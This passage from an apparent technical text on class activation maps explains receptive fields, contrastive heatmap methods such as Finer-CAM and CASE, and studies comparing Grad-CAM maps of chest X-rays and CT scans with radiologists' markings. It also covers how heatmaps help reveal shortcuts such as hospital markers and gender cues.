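An overlay places each cell over its own block of pixels, although the cell's receptive field is usually much larger. The theoretical receptive field contains every pixel that could affect the cell, and its width follows from the design of the network:

$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\, s_1 s_2 \cdots s_{l-1}, \qquad r_0 = 1$$

Here $r_l$ is the width after layer $l$, $k_l$ is the width of that layer's filter or pooling window, and $s_1$ to $s_{l-1}$ are the steps by which the earlier layers move across their input.

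The masked VGG network has 13 convolutional layers with 3 × 3 filters, and four pooling steps between them. By this formula, a cell in its last layer has a receptive field 196 pixels wide, in a picture of 224 × 224 pixels. This width accounts for the size of the blind strip. Cells in the fifth row are centred 72 pixels from the top, and their receptive fields extend half of 196, or 98, pixels below that, to pixel 170. The block of 16 × 16 pixels beneath a cell is less than 1% of its theoretical receptive field.

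Overlaying the heatmap on the image can be defended on the grounds that most of the pixels a cell can respond to hardly affect it. Suppose a network for one-dimensional signals has two layers, each with a filter three cells wide and equal weights. A cell in the second layer can respond to five pixels, which make up its theoretical receptive field. The middle pixel reaches the cell by three routes, the pixels next to it by two routes each, and the outer pixels by one each. More layers add more routes through the middle, so a cell usually depends mainly on the pixels near its centre. The part of the theoretical field with a noticeable influence is called the effective receptive field. The overlay is a good approximation when the effective field is small and centred on the cell's own block, but training can make some routes much stronger than others, so the effective field has to be measured.

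Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, did this for single cells. They changed a picture in small steps to push the features in one cell of the last layer towards zero, then recorded which pixels had changed most. For a photograph of a bear in a ResNet-101, some cells depended on a small area such as the head or an ear, while others depended on a much larger area that included the body and the background. In face recognition, cells in a 34-layer network depended on fairly fixed areas near their own position, while cells at the top of the grid in deeper networks, with 50 and 101 layers, depended on the middle of the face.

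Zhang and Günther conclude that the assumption behind the overlay fails in deeper networks. Their evidence is a few example pictures, which show that the failure occurs but not how common it is. Their procedure also finds the pixels where small changes most easily deactivate a cell, which may not be the pixels that made it active.

Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, reports figures for whole image collections. He applied each network's output layer to every cell of the final grid separately and noted the highest-scoring class. He then counted the ImageNet photographs in which at least one cell outside the object's bounding box predicted the object's class, before and after covering the contents of the box.

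| Network | Object visible | Object covered |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34.5% | 28.7% |
| EfficientNet | 55.3% | 24.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 55.2% | 34.7% |
| Swin | 89.2% | 35.8% |
| MaxViT | 90.3% | 37.9% |

Swin and MaxViT use attention, which mixes information from different parts of the picture. In at least 53% of the photographs, a background cell in Swin predicted the object's class only while the object was visible. A heatmap that highlights such a cell would suggest that the model used the background, although the evidence came from the object. In ResNet-50, background cells predict the class almost as often after the object disappears, so they seem to respond mainly to the background itself. EfficientNet is also convolutional, but its background cells predict the class less than half as often once the object is gone, so a model without attention doesn't guarantee that evidence stays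 where it started.

After Karjauv covered the object in an image, background cells in convolutional networks predicted the object's class more often for some classes. This may be partly because a covered object looks unnatural, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a cell depends only on the pixels beneath it.

Cells on the object are safer to interpret. When Karjauv covered the background instead, the share of cells on the object that predicted the right class barely changed, from 33.7% to 33.5% in ResNet-50 and from 75.2% to 76.0% in Swin. The object alone was enough for these predictions, although the rectangular boxes left some background visible around each object. Results for a single photograph may also differ from the average.

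BagNet is a convolutional network in which each cell of the last layer depends on only a small patch of the picture. It replaces most of the 3 × 3 filters in a ResNet with 1 × 1 filters, which add nothing to the receptive field because $k_l - 1$ is zero. It then scores each patch separately and averages the scores. Painting over the rest of the photograph can't change a cell's value, so the cause of a bright cell must lie within its patch. The class activation map is therefore exact for cells and shows which small patches supplied the evidence. However, no cell can recognise anything larger than a patch, such as how the parts of an animal fit together. Karjauv cites this earlier work as evidence that a classifier can do well with local cues even if it largely ignores their arrangement.

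### Bright cells that lower the probability

A class activation map explains the class score, while a classifier's answer depends on how that score compares with the others. In the example with a dog and a cat, the network gave "cat" a probability of about 73%, and the top left cell was as bright as any other in the cat map. Subtracting the dog map from the cat map gives a different impression:

$$M_{\text{cat}} - M_{\text{dog}} = \begin{pmatrix} -8 & 0 \\ 6 & 6 \end{pmatrix}$$

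The top left cell supports "dog" much more than "cat". If we erase its features, the cat score falls from 3 to 2, but the dog score falls from 2 to −1. The probability of "cat" then rises from 73% to about 95%. Someone who saw only the cat map would conclude that the top left corner helped lead the model to answer "cat", when it was the main evidence against that answer.

In a pooled network without biases, this difference also accounts for the ratio between the two probabilities, because softmax turns differences between scores into ratios between probabilities:

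$$\log\frac{P_c}{P_d} = S_c - S_d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y}\big(M_c(x,y) - M_d(x,y)\big)$$

*CAPE* (2024) points out that scaled values are not comparable across classes, so viewing two finished heatmaps side by side is no substitute for subtracting the original values.

The class score is still the right thing to explain for some questions. For example, a model that checks an X-ray for several conditions may compute each condition's probability from that condition's score alone. A person may also want to know everything that counts towards "cat", including features that cats share with dogs. But a map of one class's score does not explain why the model preferred that class to another.

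### Finer-CAM and CASE

In Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, the comparison becomes part of the method. Their example is the blue grosbeak, a bird that resembles another species, the grandala. Both have blue bodies, and the main difference is the colour of their wings. Grad-CAM highlights the body for both species, since blue feathers raise both scores. Finer-CAM subtracts the weights for the similar class before it computes the map:

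$$\alpha_k^{c,d} = \alpha_k^c - \gamma\, \alpha_k^d$$

The setting $\gamma$ controls how strong the comparison is. At 0 the result is ordinary Grad-CAM, and at 1 it is the map of the difference between the scores. Zhang, Gu and colleagues use 0.6 and average the weights over comparisons with the three most similar classes. The method doesn't require a photograph of the other species, because the classifier already has weights for it.

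With a strength of 0.6 and "dog" as the only comparison, the cat map in the example becomes −3.2 and 0 in the top row and 5.2 in both cells of the bottom row. After clipping, only the bottom row is bright. With a strength of 0.3, the top left cell would be 0.4 and would appear as weak evidence for the cat. A strength below 1 can therefore give a cell a different sign from the full difference.

The order of the steps matters too. Clipping the dog map before subtracting it removes the evidence against the dog in the bottom row, so the difference there is 4 instead of 6. Zhang, Gu and colleagues found that subtracting finished maps gave noisy results.

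To test the method, they trained classifiers for birds, cars and other categories with many similar classes, using features from CLIP. They covered the brightest 5% of pixels in each heatmap and measured the relative drop, which is the fall in the target class's probability minus the fall in the most similar class's probability:

$$\text{RD} = (p_c - p_c^*) - (p_d - p_d^*)$$

The asterisks mark the probabilities after covering. A large relative drop means that the covered pixels helped the model tell the two classes apart. On Birds-525, a collection of bird photographs, the relative drop was 0.192 with Finer-CAM and 0.174 with Grad-CAM. Combining Finer-CAM's comparison with LayerCAM or Score-CAM gave similar gains. The ordinary deletion score barely changed, from 0.079 to 0.076 on Birds-525, and stayed at 0.024 on two other datasets.

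Zhang, Gu and colleagues reply that deletion is the wrong test, since it follows the whole curve and only the target class. This is reasonable, but the relative drop favours their method because it rewards a heatmap for separating the target from a similar class, which is what Finer-CAM aims to do. The relative drop was 0.198 when they compared the target only with the model's second most probable class, and 0.174 when they used the fourth, the same as without any comparison. They also consulted the relative drop when they chose the strength of 0.6. The results support using Finer-CAM to explain why the model chose one bird over another, but they don't show that it describes the chosen bird's score any better.

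Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested how often heatmaps for two classes coincide. For each ImageNet photograph that a network classified correctly, they made one map for the most probable class and another for the second most probable. They measured how many of the brightest 5% of pixels the two maps shared. A method passed if the median overlap was significantly below 50%.

CASE, the new method that Williamson and colleagues propose, passed on all four networks. On ResNet-50, the only other method to pass was Score-CAM. Grad-CAM passed only on DenseNet-201, and even that result depended on the choice of layer. It failed when Williamson and colleagues took the feature maps from the final normalisation layer, directly before pooling, instead of from the last convolutional layer. This counts against the idea that the low overlap reflected how the network tells classes apart, because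 the normalisation layer is closer to the class scores.

Williamson and colleagues treat a high overlap as a failure of the heatmap. This is too harsh for networks with global average pooling, where Grad-CAM's values at the last layer are exact. If both maps are bright in the same place, the features there raise both scores. In a photograph of a terrier, for example, the dog's face may be the only evidence for either of two breeds. The overlap is a problem for someone who wants to know why the network chose one breed over the other, but a map of a single score can't show that. A low overlap isn't enough to show that a heatmap is right either, since two maps of random noise would also overlap little.

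CASE takes the gradient $g_c$ of the target class and removes the part it has in common with the average gradient $\bar{g}$ of three classes that the model often confuses with it:

$$g_c^{\perp} = g_c - \frac{\langle g_c, \bar{g}\rangle}{\lVert \bar{g}\rVert^2}\,\bar{g}$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The remainder has an inner product of zero with the average gradient. Multiplying the remainder by the feature maps and clipping the result gives the heatmap.

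CASE can make the maps of two classes less alike without showing which cells favour one class over the other. In the example, the weights of the two feature maps are 1 and 2 for "cat" and 3 and −1 for "dog". The inner product of the cat and dog weights is 1 × 3 − 2 × 1 = 1, and the squared length of the dog weights is 10, so CASE subtracts a tenth of the dog weights from the cat weights, leaving 0.7 and 2.1. The resulting cat map is 2.8 and 0 in the top row and 4.2 in both cells of the bottom row. The top left cell is dimmer than the bottom row but still fairly bright, even though erasing it would raise the cat's probability to 95%.

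Williamson and colleagues also covered the brightest 5% of pixels and measured how far the probability of the correct class fell. On ResNet-50, the average fall was 0.141 for CASE and 0.136 for Grad-CAM, which is not a significant difference. On ConvNeXt, CASE did significantly better than Ablation-CAM and LayerCAM. On VGG-19, CASE (0.132) did significantly worse than LayerCAM (0.154) and Score-CAM (0.147), but better than Grad-CAM++ (0.102). Williamson and colleagues suggest that the pixels that distinguish a class are not always the ones that lower its probability most when removed. CASE therefore changes which evidence a person sees, but it was not consistently better or worse than the other methods in this test of faithfulness.

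### The same location for different reasons

Even if we know that a model used the dog's face, a heatmap can't show whether it used the outline of the ears, the texture of the fur, the colour or a combination of these. This is because each cell contains only the sum of the contributions from all the feature maps.

Suppose two networks each have one filter that responds to the shape of a dog's ears and another that responds to fur. In one photograph, both filters have a value of 4 in the same cell and 0 everywhere else. For the class "dog", the first network gives the ear filter a weight of 3 and the fur filter a weight of 0, and the second does the reverse. Both networks produce the same class activation map, with 12 in that cell and 0 elsewhere, and the same score for "dog". But if the dog were shaved, the first network would still detect its ears, while the second would have no evidence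 for "dog".

The overlapping maps that Williamson and colleagues found show the same problem within a single network. If the same pixels are bright for two breeds, their location alone can't explain why the network chose one over the other.

One reply is that the information is available before the final sum. For a pooled network, we can split each cell into its products $w_k^c f_k(x,y)$ and see that the shape filter supplied all 12 points in one case and the fur filter in the other. This works in the example because the filters have names. In a real network, a person has to work out what hundreds of filters each respond to, and many may respond to more than one thing.

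Zhang, Gu and colleagues use Finer-CAM to locate the differences a bird classifier detects between two species, then use CLIP to make a heatmap for a described feature, such as "red epaulets", the red patches on a blackbird's shoulders. If the two maps agree, they take this as a sign that the classifier recognises the feature. In one of their examples, the classifier's map is brightest at the bird's crest, and in another at the blue parts of the head. The comparison narrows down which features the classifier might be using, but it still relies on location, so a classifier that responds to the crest's colour and one that responds to its shape could both produce maps that match the CLIP map for "crest". Telling them apart would require changing one property while keeping the other, for example by recolouring the crest.

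A network's heatmaps can also change radically while it keeps most of its accuracy. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) showed this in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* by fine-tuning trained networks to change their heatmaps. Taimeskhanov and colleagues contrast this with their own experiment, in which they masked part of a network but didn't design it to fool a particular heatmap method.

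A reassuring heatmap is weak evidence about a model when the supplier had a reason to make it look that way. A company could, in principle, fine-tune a classifier that relies on an applicant's appearance until its heatmaps highlight something harmless. Some of the change in a heatmap may reflect a real change in the model, since a network can work differently after fine-tuning even if its accuracy is similar. In a network with global average pooling, the class activation map still adds up to the score, because the derivation holds for any weights. But fine-tuning can change which cells carry the evidence, and earlier layers can move evidence into those cells from other parts of the picture.

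### What a bright cell establishes in each kind of network

How much a person can conclude from a bright cell depends on the network's final layers and on how far information spreads across the image before reaching that cell. The table applies to maps from the last layer that have not been clipped or rescaled.

| Network and map | What a bright cell establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
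| Convolutional, with global average pooling and one linear layer; class activation map, Grad-CAM or HiResCAM | The features in the cell raised the class score by exactly this amount, up to a constant factor | Which pixels produced those features |
| BagNet; class activation map | The same, and the evidence lies within the cell's small patch | Which pixels in the patch mattered |
| Convolutional, with one fully connected layer and no pooling; HiResCAM | The features in the cell raised the class score by exactly this amount | Which pixels produced those features |
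| The same network; Grad-CAM | The cell contains patterns that count towards the class on average across the picture | Whether the network used them in this cell |
| Convolutional, with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16; HiResCAM | Strengthening all the features in the cell very slightly would raise the class score | How far the score would fall without the cell |
| Transformer with averaged patch tokens; class activation map | The token raised the class score by exactly this amount, up to a constant factor | Which part of the picture its information came from |
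| Transformer with a class token; Grad-CAM or HiResCAM on the final patch tokens | Nothing, because these tokens don't affect the score and the map is zero everywhere | Which patches the model used |

Except in BagNet, these maps alone don't show that the model relied on the pixels under a bright cell. If a ResNet classifies a photograph as "train" and the map has a bright cell over the tracks, the map shows that the features in that cell raised the score for "train". To test whether the tracks were responsible, someone has to replace them in the photograph, leave the train unchanged and run the network again. If the score for "train" falls sharply with several realistic replacements, such as grass, gravel and road, the network probably relied on the tracks.

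## Heatmaps on medical images compared with experts' markings

Hospitals keep large archives of scans with written reports, and software can extract a label such as "pneumonia" from a report. Outlines of the disease are much scarcer because a specialist has to draw each one. Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalPatchNet*, trained their networks on 223,414 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection with whole-image labels. CheXlocalize, the related collection with radiologists' outlines, has only 902 X-rays. Class activation maps were appealing because they might locate disease using only whole-image labels, and many networks could produce them without changes. For example, DenseNet-121, a common choice for chest X-rays, already ends in global average pooling and one linear layer.

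Researchers have since used heatmaps with classifiers for tuberculosis on X-rays, pulmonary embolism on CT scans and anaemia on photographs of the retina. Some wanted to locate the disease, while others wanted to check that the classifier responded to it and not to an irrelevant part of the image.

### ChestX-ray8 and CheXNet

In 2017, Wang, Peng and colleagues helped establish the practice of comparing heatmaps with experts' markings when they released ChestX-ray8, a set of frontal chest X-rays with disease labels mined from reports. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* describes its benchmark for classifying and locating disease using only those labels. Wang and colleagues made class activation maps, drew boxes around the bright areas and compared them with boxes drawn by hand. *Deep Mining Generation of Lung Cancer Malignancy Models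 from Chest X-ray Images* reports that only a small subset of the images in the expanded version, ChestX-ray14, have hand-drawn boxes. The comparison measured how well the maps located disease, but did not test whether the classifier's answer depended on the tissue inside the boxes.

CheXNet, by Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, is a DenseNet-121 trained on ChestX-ray14. It detected pneumonia well, and a version of it covered all 14 findings in the collection. The CheXNet paper used class activation maps to illustrate predictions on a few X-rays. These heatmaps looked convincing, but the paper measured only how well the network classified X-rays, not how often the heatmaps were right.

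### Heatmaps against networks trained on locations

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight heatmap methods on two public collections of chest X-rays. One has outlines of pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), and the other has boxes around pneumonia. The researchers trained Inception v3 and DenseNet-121 to detect each disease. The test sets contained 246 X-rays with pneumothorax and 601 with pneumonia.

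Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM were the only methods from the class activation family. The others were input gradients, Integrated Gradients, smoothed versions of both, guided backpropagation and XRAI, which builds on Integrated Gradients but adds up importance over whole regions.

Arun and colleagues measured localisation by the area under the precision-recall curve because the marked areas are small compared with the rest of the X-ray. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that belong to the disease, and recall is the share of the disease's pixels that the map highlights. Suppose an X-ray has 1,000 pixels and a pneumothorax covers 20 of them. If a map highlights 50 pixels, 10 of them in the pneumothorax, its precision is 20% and its recall is 50%. Lowering the threshold for highlighting a pixel raises recall and usually lowers precision, and the curve plots the two against each other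 as the threshold changes. A random map would score about 0.02 in this example, the share of the image that the disease covers. Scores therefore tend to be lower for small findings than for large ones, even if the maps are equally good.

| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients (worst method) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of all training and validation markings | 0.142 | 0.465 |
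| XRAI (best method) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained on locations | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The average marking is the same for every patient, whatever the X-ray shows. It works as a baseline because each disease tends to appear in certain parts of the chest. Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from it on pneumothorax and scored lower on pneumonia. Only XRAI scored higher than the average marking on both.

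The networks trained on locations were U-Net, which draws outlines, and RetinaNet, which draws boxes. They learned from experts' markings, which the classifiers didn't have, so their better results show how useful those markings are for this task but don't prove that the heatmaps misrepresent the classifiers. Arun and colleagues recommend such networks for locating disease.

They also randomised the Inception network's weights from the output down and compared the new maps with the old ones using structural similarity (SSIM). A method passed if the two maps became less alike than maps of two different X-rays usually are. Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation passed on both collections, while XRAI, the best at locating disease, failed on both. Guided backpropagation's maps had hardly changed in the tests by Adebayo and colleagues. This test may have been easier to pass, because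 chest X-rays look much alike and their heatmaps may too.

To test repeatability, Arun and colleagues trained the Inception network twice and compared the maps from the two versions. For reproducibility, they compared Inception's maps with DenseNet's. They set the pass mark at a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.5. Grad-CAM failed both tests on pneumothorax and passed both on pneumonia. Two U-Nets scored 0.976 on pneumothorax, although this may partly reflect how much of their output is blank.

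Low repeatability is a practical problem for a hospital if its heatmaps highlight different areas after it retrains its classifier. It is weaker evidence against the heatmaps, because two equally accurate networks may rely on different evidence, and faithful heatmaps should then differ. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that the heatmaps don't have to agree, but consider some stability desirable.

### Heatmaps against radiologists

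An overlap score is hard to judge without knowing how well radiologists do, since they also disagree about where a disease ends. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) therefore had two groups of radiologists outline ten kinds of findings on the same X-rays. They used one group's outlines as the reference and compared it with both the heatmaps and the outlines of the other group, which had three radiologists.

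They tested seven heatmap methods, including Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM and occlusion. The networks were DenseNet-121, ResNet-152 and Inception-v4, each in an ensemble of 30 trained copies. An automatic rule turned each heatmap into an outline, and a different rule, tuned on validation images, gave similar results. They measured the average IoU and the hit rate, which is the share of X-rays where the heatmap's brightest point lies inside the reference outline. To compare hit rates, the radiologists marked the point they considered most representative.

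The two measures can give conflicting results. In one X-ray with a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), the heatmap had an IoU of only 0.078 but counted as a hit. In another with an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the area around the heart), a radiologist's outline had an IoU of 0.682, but the chosen point missed.

Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 generally located the findings best. In the July 2022 version of the preprint, its IoU was on average 26.6% lower than the radiologists', in relative terms, and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. Its IoU was 76.2% lower than theirs for lung lesions, but 56.1% higher for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. Its IoU was also higher for atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung. Its hit rate was not significantly better than the radiologists' for any finding.

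Saporta and colleagues counted only X-rays on which the network had recognised the finding, so that classification errors would not lower the heatmaps' scores. The radiologists also had an advantage, because they knew which findings were present before they drew. Using 30 copies of the network helped the heatmaps too, as a single copy had a lower IoU for all ten findings and a lower hit rate for six.

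The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in October 2022. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* presented it as a warning about whether the methods were ready for use in hospitals. Saporta and colleagues say the poor overlap could come from either the network or the heatmap method.

### Small nodules and thin tubes on a coarse grid

Grad-CAM fell furthest behind the radiologists on findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places on one X-ray. The coarse grid of the last feature maps explains at least part of this gap.

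DenseNet-121 reduces an input of 224 × 224 pixels to a 7 × 7 grid. Doubling the width and height of the input gives 14 × 14 cells. Suppose the X-ray covers 35 × 35 cm and contains a round nodule 1 cm across. The nodule's area is about 0.8 cm², while each cell covers 25 cm² on the coarser grid and 6.25 cm² on the finer one. Even if the map highlights only the cell containing the nodule, the IoU is 0.03 on the 7 × 7 grid and 0.13 on the 14 × 14 grid.

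The hit rate also falls. After linear enlargement, the brightest point of a heatmap lies at the centre of a cell. If the nodule is equally likely to lie anywhere in its cell, it covers the centre in only about 3% of cases on the coarser grid and 13% on the finer one. The network can still detect the nodule reliably, because the layers below the grid process the image in more detail. A doctor can use the heatmap to decide which part of the lung to examine, but not to locate the nodule's edge.

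Thin objects have the same problem. A tube 3 mm wide and 20 cm long has an area of 6 cm². If it runs straight down one column of the 14 × 14 grid, it passes through eight cells with a total area of 50 cm², so a map that highlights all eight has an IoU of 0.12. This may be why Saporta and colleagues found that the network recognised support devices, a class that includes tubes and pacemakers, very well but the heatmaps located them poorly. The network's AUROC, the probability that it gives a random X-ray with the finding a higher score than a random one without it, was 0.969, while the heatmaps had an IoU of 0.163 and a hit rate of 0.357. A large effusion covers many cells, so an error of half a cell along its edge matters less.

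The network's confidence also mattered. Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM located findings better when the network was more certain of them.

Adding attention modules to a network may help its heatmaps locate nodules. *Deep Mining Generation* compared Grad-CAM maps with the bounding boxes in ChestX-ray14 and found that the maps located nodules relatively poorly in two networks without attention modules and better in a ResNet-50 with them. The paper presents selected images, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

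*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports much higher overlap, with an average IoU of 0.72 between Grad-CAM maps and radiologists' outlines on 912 lung CT images. The maps missed or barely highlighted a few lesions, which were typically under 3 mm or low in contrast. On a 14 × 14 grid over a slice 35 cm wide, a 3 mm nodule fills about 1% of a cell. Small nodules could not reach an average IoU of 0.72 on such a grid, so probably either most of the lesions were large or the maps were finer.

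### Lung CT, breast MRI and prostate tissue

Newer studies cover more organs and types of network, but some measure more than others. In *Seeing Isn’t Always Believing*, Panboonyuen (2026) examined Grad-CAM on lung cancer CT with five networks: ResNet-50, ResNet-101, DenseNet-161, EfficientNet-B0 and the transformer ViT-Base. The dataset has 1,190 slices from 110 patients, each labelled normal, benign or malignant. Accuracy ranged from 83% for EfficientNet-B0 to 89% for ViT-Base.

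The paper defines three measures for the heatmaps. Localisation accuracy is the share of the tumour that the map covers, so a map covering the whole slice would get a perfect score. Perturbation-based faithfulness is the fall in the class's output after the highlighted area is masked. Consistency is the average IoU between maps from networks trained from different random starting points. Panboonyuen reports no values for any of these measures, and the only evidence about the heatmaps is ten example slices.

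In these examples, the ResNet maps were diffuse, and the EfficientNet-B0 maps marked some malignant areas but missed others. The DenseNet-161 maps often highlighted the edge of the image, which Panboonyuen takes as a sign that the network relied on something other than the disease. Masking the edge and running the network again would have tested this.

According to the abstract, Grad-CAM becomes much less faithful on vision transformers, but the results describe ViT-Base's maps as the most precise at marking malignant areas. Both could be true, since a map can mark a tumour without showing what the model used, but ten pictures are too few to establish either. The paper's formula assumes a convolutional layer, and the paper doesn't specify which transformer layer supplied the maps. The choice matters because Grad-CAM is zero at the final patch tokens of a transformer that classifies from a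 class token. The study offers a useful list of things to measure, but only weak evidence about how Grad-CAM performs on lung cancer.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (September 2026) compares heatmap methods on breast MRI. In its example of a malignant lesion, Grad-CAM highlighted the right region, but more diffusely than most other methods. In its example without a lesion, the methods highlighted different places, and there was no outline to show which was right. The classifier found only 53% of the malignant cases, so a heatmap on the lesion in one case it recognised is little evidence about the 47% it missed.

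*Beyond Occlusion* (2025) looked for a faster substitute for occlusion on images of prostate tissue, measuring faithfulness with ROAD, the test that fills removed pixels from their neighbours. Grad-CAM++ and the ordinary class activation map did similarly on the most important areas, but Grad-CAM++ did better when the test included less important ones. The study chose the ordinary map because it was faster, at about 0.04 seconds per image, and kept negative values.

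Those negative values are useful in pathology. An expert who had not seen the occlusion maps judged that both methods picked out tissue patterns typical of cancer. The class activation map also picked out patterns of non-cancerous tissue, as evidence against cancer. Grad-CAM++ can't show these because it discards negative evidence. This is only one person's judgement, but the study also tested how the model's output changed, which makes it stronger than a comparison of pictures alone.

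### Clinicians' ratings and eye movements

Asking clinicians whether a heatmap looks right measures its plausibility. *PulmoX-Net* reports such a review of 100 Grad-CAM maps of chest X-rays. In 93% of them, the highlighted area lay completely or partly on the lungs or chest, and in 95% it completely or partly matched where the reviewers expected the abnormality. The average rating was 4.39 out of 5. Counting partial overlap is generous, since the chest fills most of a chest X-ray. The review also included only X-rays that the network had classified correctly, so it doesn't show how the maps look when the network is wrong. Even among these correctly classified X-rays, the reviewers saw signs in 9% of the maps that the network had responded to artefacts in the image.

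A high rating from clinicians doesn't guarantee that a heatmap method depends on the model. Arun and colleagues found that guided backpropagation located disease no better than the average marking, though they cite a study in which ophthalmologists and optometrists rated it highly.

Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, used eye tracking instead of ratings to compare Grad-CAM maps with where five radiologists looked on chest X-rays. On one measure, the maps matched a radiologist's gaze about as well as another radiologist's gaze did. The researchers did not separate the maps by disease, so the result concerns attention to the image in general. Radiologists also look at healthy areas to rule out disease, so a map that matched their gaze perfectly would not necessarily mark the disease.

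### When the heatmap and the outline disagree

If a heatmap misses the area that an expert outlined, the map may not accurately show what the model used, or it may correctly show that the model used something outside the outline. A better heatmap method would help only in the first case, while in the second the model may need to change.

In one chest CT study, misplaced highlights probably came from the heatmap method rather than the model. Draelos and Carin made Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps for AxialNet, a network trained on RAD-ChestCT, a collection of 36,316 scans labeled for 83 abnormalities. For two lung abnormalities, Grad-CAM highlighted the body wall and the heart, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. The model and the scans were the same, so the difference comes entirely from how the two methods weight the feature maps. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might have wrongly rejected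 the model.

HiResCAM's map is provably right for networks with one fully connected layer after the last feature maps. The main text of the HiResCAM paper doesn't describe AxialNet's final layers, so it's unclear whether this guarantee covers AxialNet. The network can't average those feature maps before a single linear layer, because the HiResCAM and Grad-CAM maps would then have been identical. If it has several fully connected layers, HiResCAM's map is more likely to be right but isn't guaranteed to be. Draelos and Carin also show only selected examples, so they don't establish how often Grad-CAM highlights the wrong organ.

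Possible causes of Grad-CAM's poor results on DenseNet-121 in the study by Saporta and colleagues include the coarse grid and information that reached a cell from other parts of the X-ray. Averaging the gradients is an unlikely cause, because the standard DenseNet-121 ends in global average pooling, which makes Grad-CAM exact for each cell if the feature maps come from directly before the pooling.

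Wienholt and colleagues removed the second of these. Their network, MedicalPatchNet, works like BagNet. It cuts a 512 × 512-pixel X-ray into an 8 × 8 grid of patches, scores each patch separately and averages the scores, so a patch's high score must come from the patch itself. Its AUROC was 0.907, almost the same as the 0.908 of an ordinary EfficientNetV2-S.

On the CheXlocalize outlines, MedicalPatchNet had an average hit rate of 0.485, compared with 0.376 for Grad-CAM on the ordinary network. The improvement suggests that keeping evidence tied to its location in the image makes heatmaps better at locating disease, although the two networks may also have learned to use different evidence. MedicalPatchNet still missed in just over half the cases. Its map accurately shows which patches the model used, so either the patches were too coarse to hit the outline or the model's strongest evidence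 was outside it.

Arun and colleagues give examples of diagnostic evidence outside the experts' outlines. Doctors treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest tube, so a tube on an X-ray suggests a pneumothorax, but much of the tube may lie outside the outlined area. Small lung volumes and an image from a portable machine can suggest that the patient is in hospital, which makes pneumonia more likely. Arun and colleagues suggest that future studies also test how well heatmaps locate such features, which would require experts to outline the tubes as well as the disease.

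## Whether heatmaps reveal shortcuts and improve human judgement

The practical case for heatmaps is that they let a person tell when a model is right for the wrong reason. If a classifier labels a photograph "train" and the heatmap is bright over the tracks, high accuracy on ordinary photographs is no longer reassuring. The map has to be faithful, and the person has to notice the odd highlight and work out what it means, without losing confidence in models that work properly. Researchers have tested how well developers, crowd workers and clinicians do this.

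### The doctor and nurse classifier

Selvaraju and colleagues give an example of heatmaps revealing a shortcut. They fine-tuned VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the 250 most relevant pictures of each from an image search engine. The network did well on other pictures from the search engine, but its accuracy on the test set was only 82%. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network mistook several female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women.

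With those proportions, a rule that labels every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would be right for 85.5% of the search results. If the pictures showed equal numbers of men and women in each job, it would be right half the time. Selvaraju and colleagues added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, kept the number of pictures per class the same and retrained the network. Its accuracy on a more balanced test set was 90%.

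The improvement suggests that the fault was real, but it is less clear how much the heatmaps helped to find it. Looking through the misclassified pictures might have led to the same idea, and nobody tested this by searching for the fault without heatmaps. The maps also didn't identify gender, because a bright face could mean that the network responded to glasses or a surgical mask. The pattern of errors and the make-up of the search results made gender the likely explanation.

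### Hospital markers on chest X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, investigated a shortcut they already suspected. They trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The labels marked pneumonia on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH X-rays. Ranking X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. A network trained on both collections reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

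A network trained only to recognise the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its class activation maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side. The maps show that the networks that detected pneumonia could have used the token as a shortcut, but not that they did, because the maps explain only the network that identified the hospital.

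The evidence that pneumonia networks exploited the hospital came from an experiment without heatmaps. Zech and colleagues put together training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each place. Every set had the same overall rate of pneumonia, 5%, but the cases were divided differently between the two hospitals:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
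|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The networks did better at the hospitals in their training data when the hospital was a stronger predictor of the diagnosis. In Indiana, networks trained on data where rates of the diagnosis differed between hospitals did worse than those trained on equal rates.

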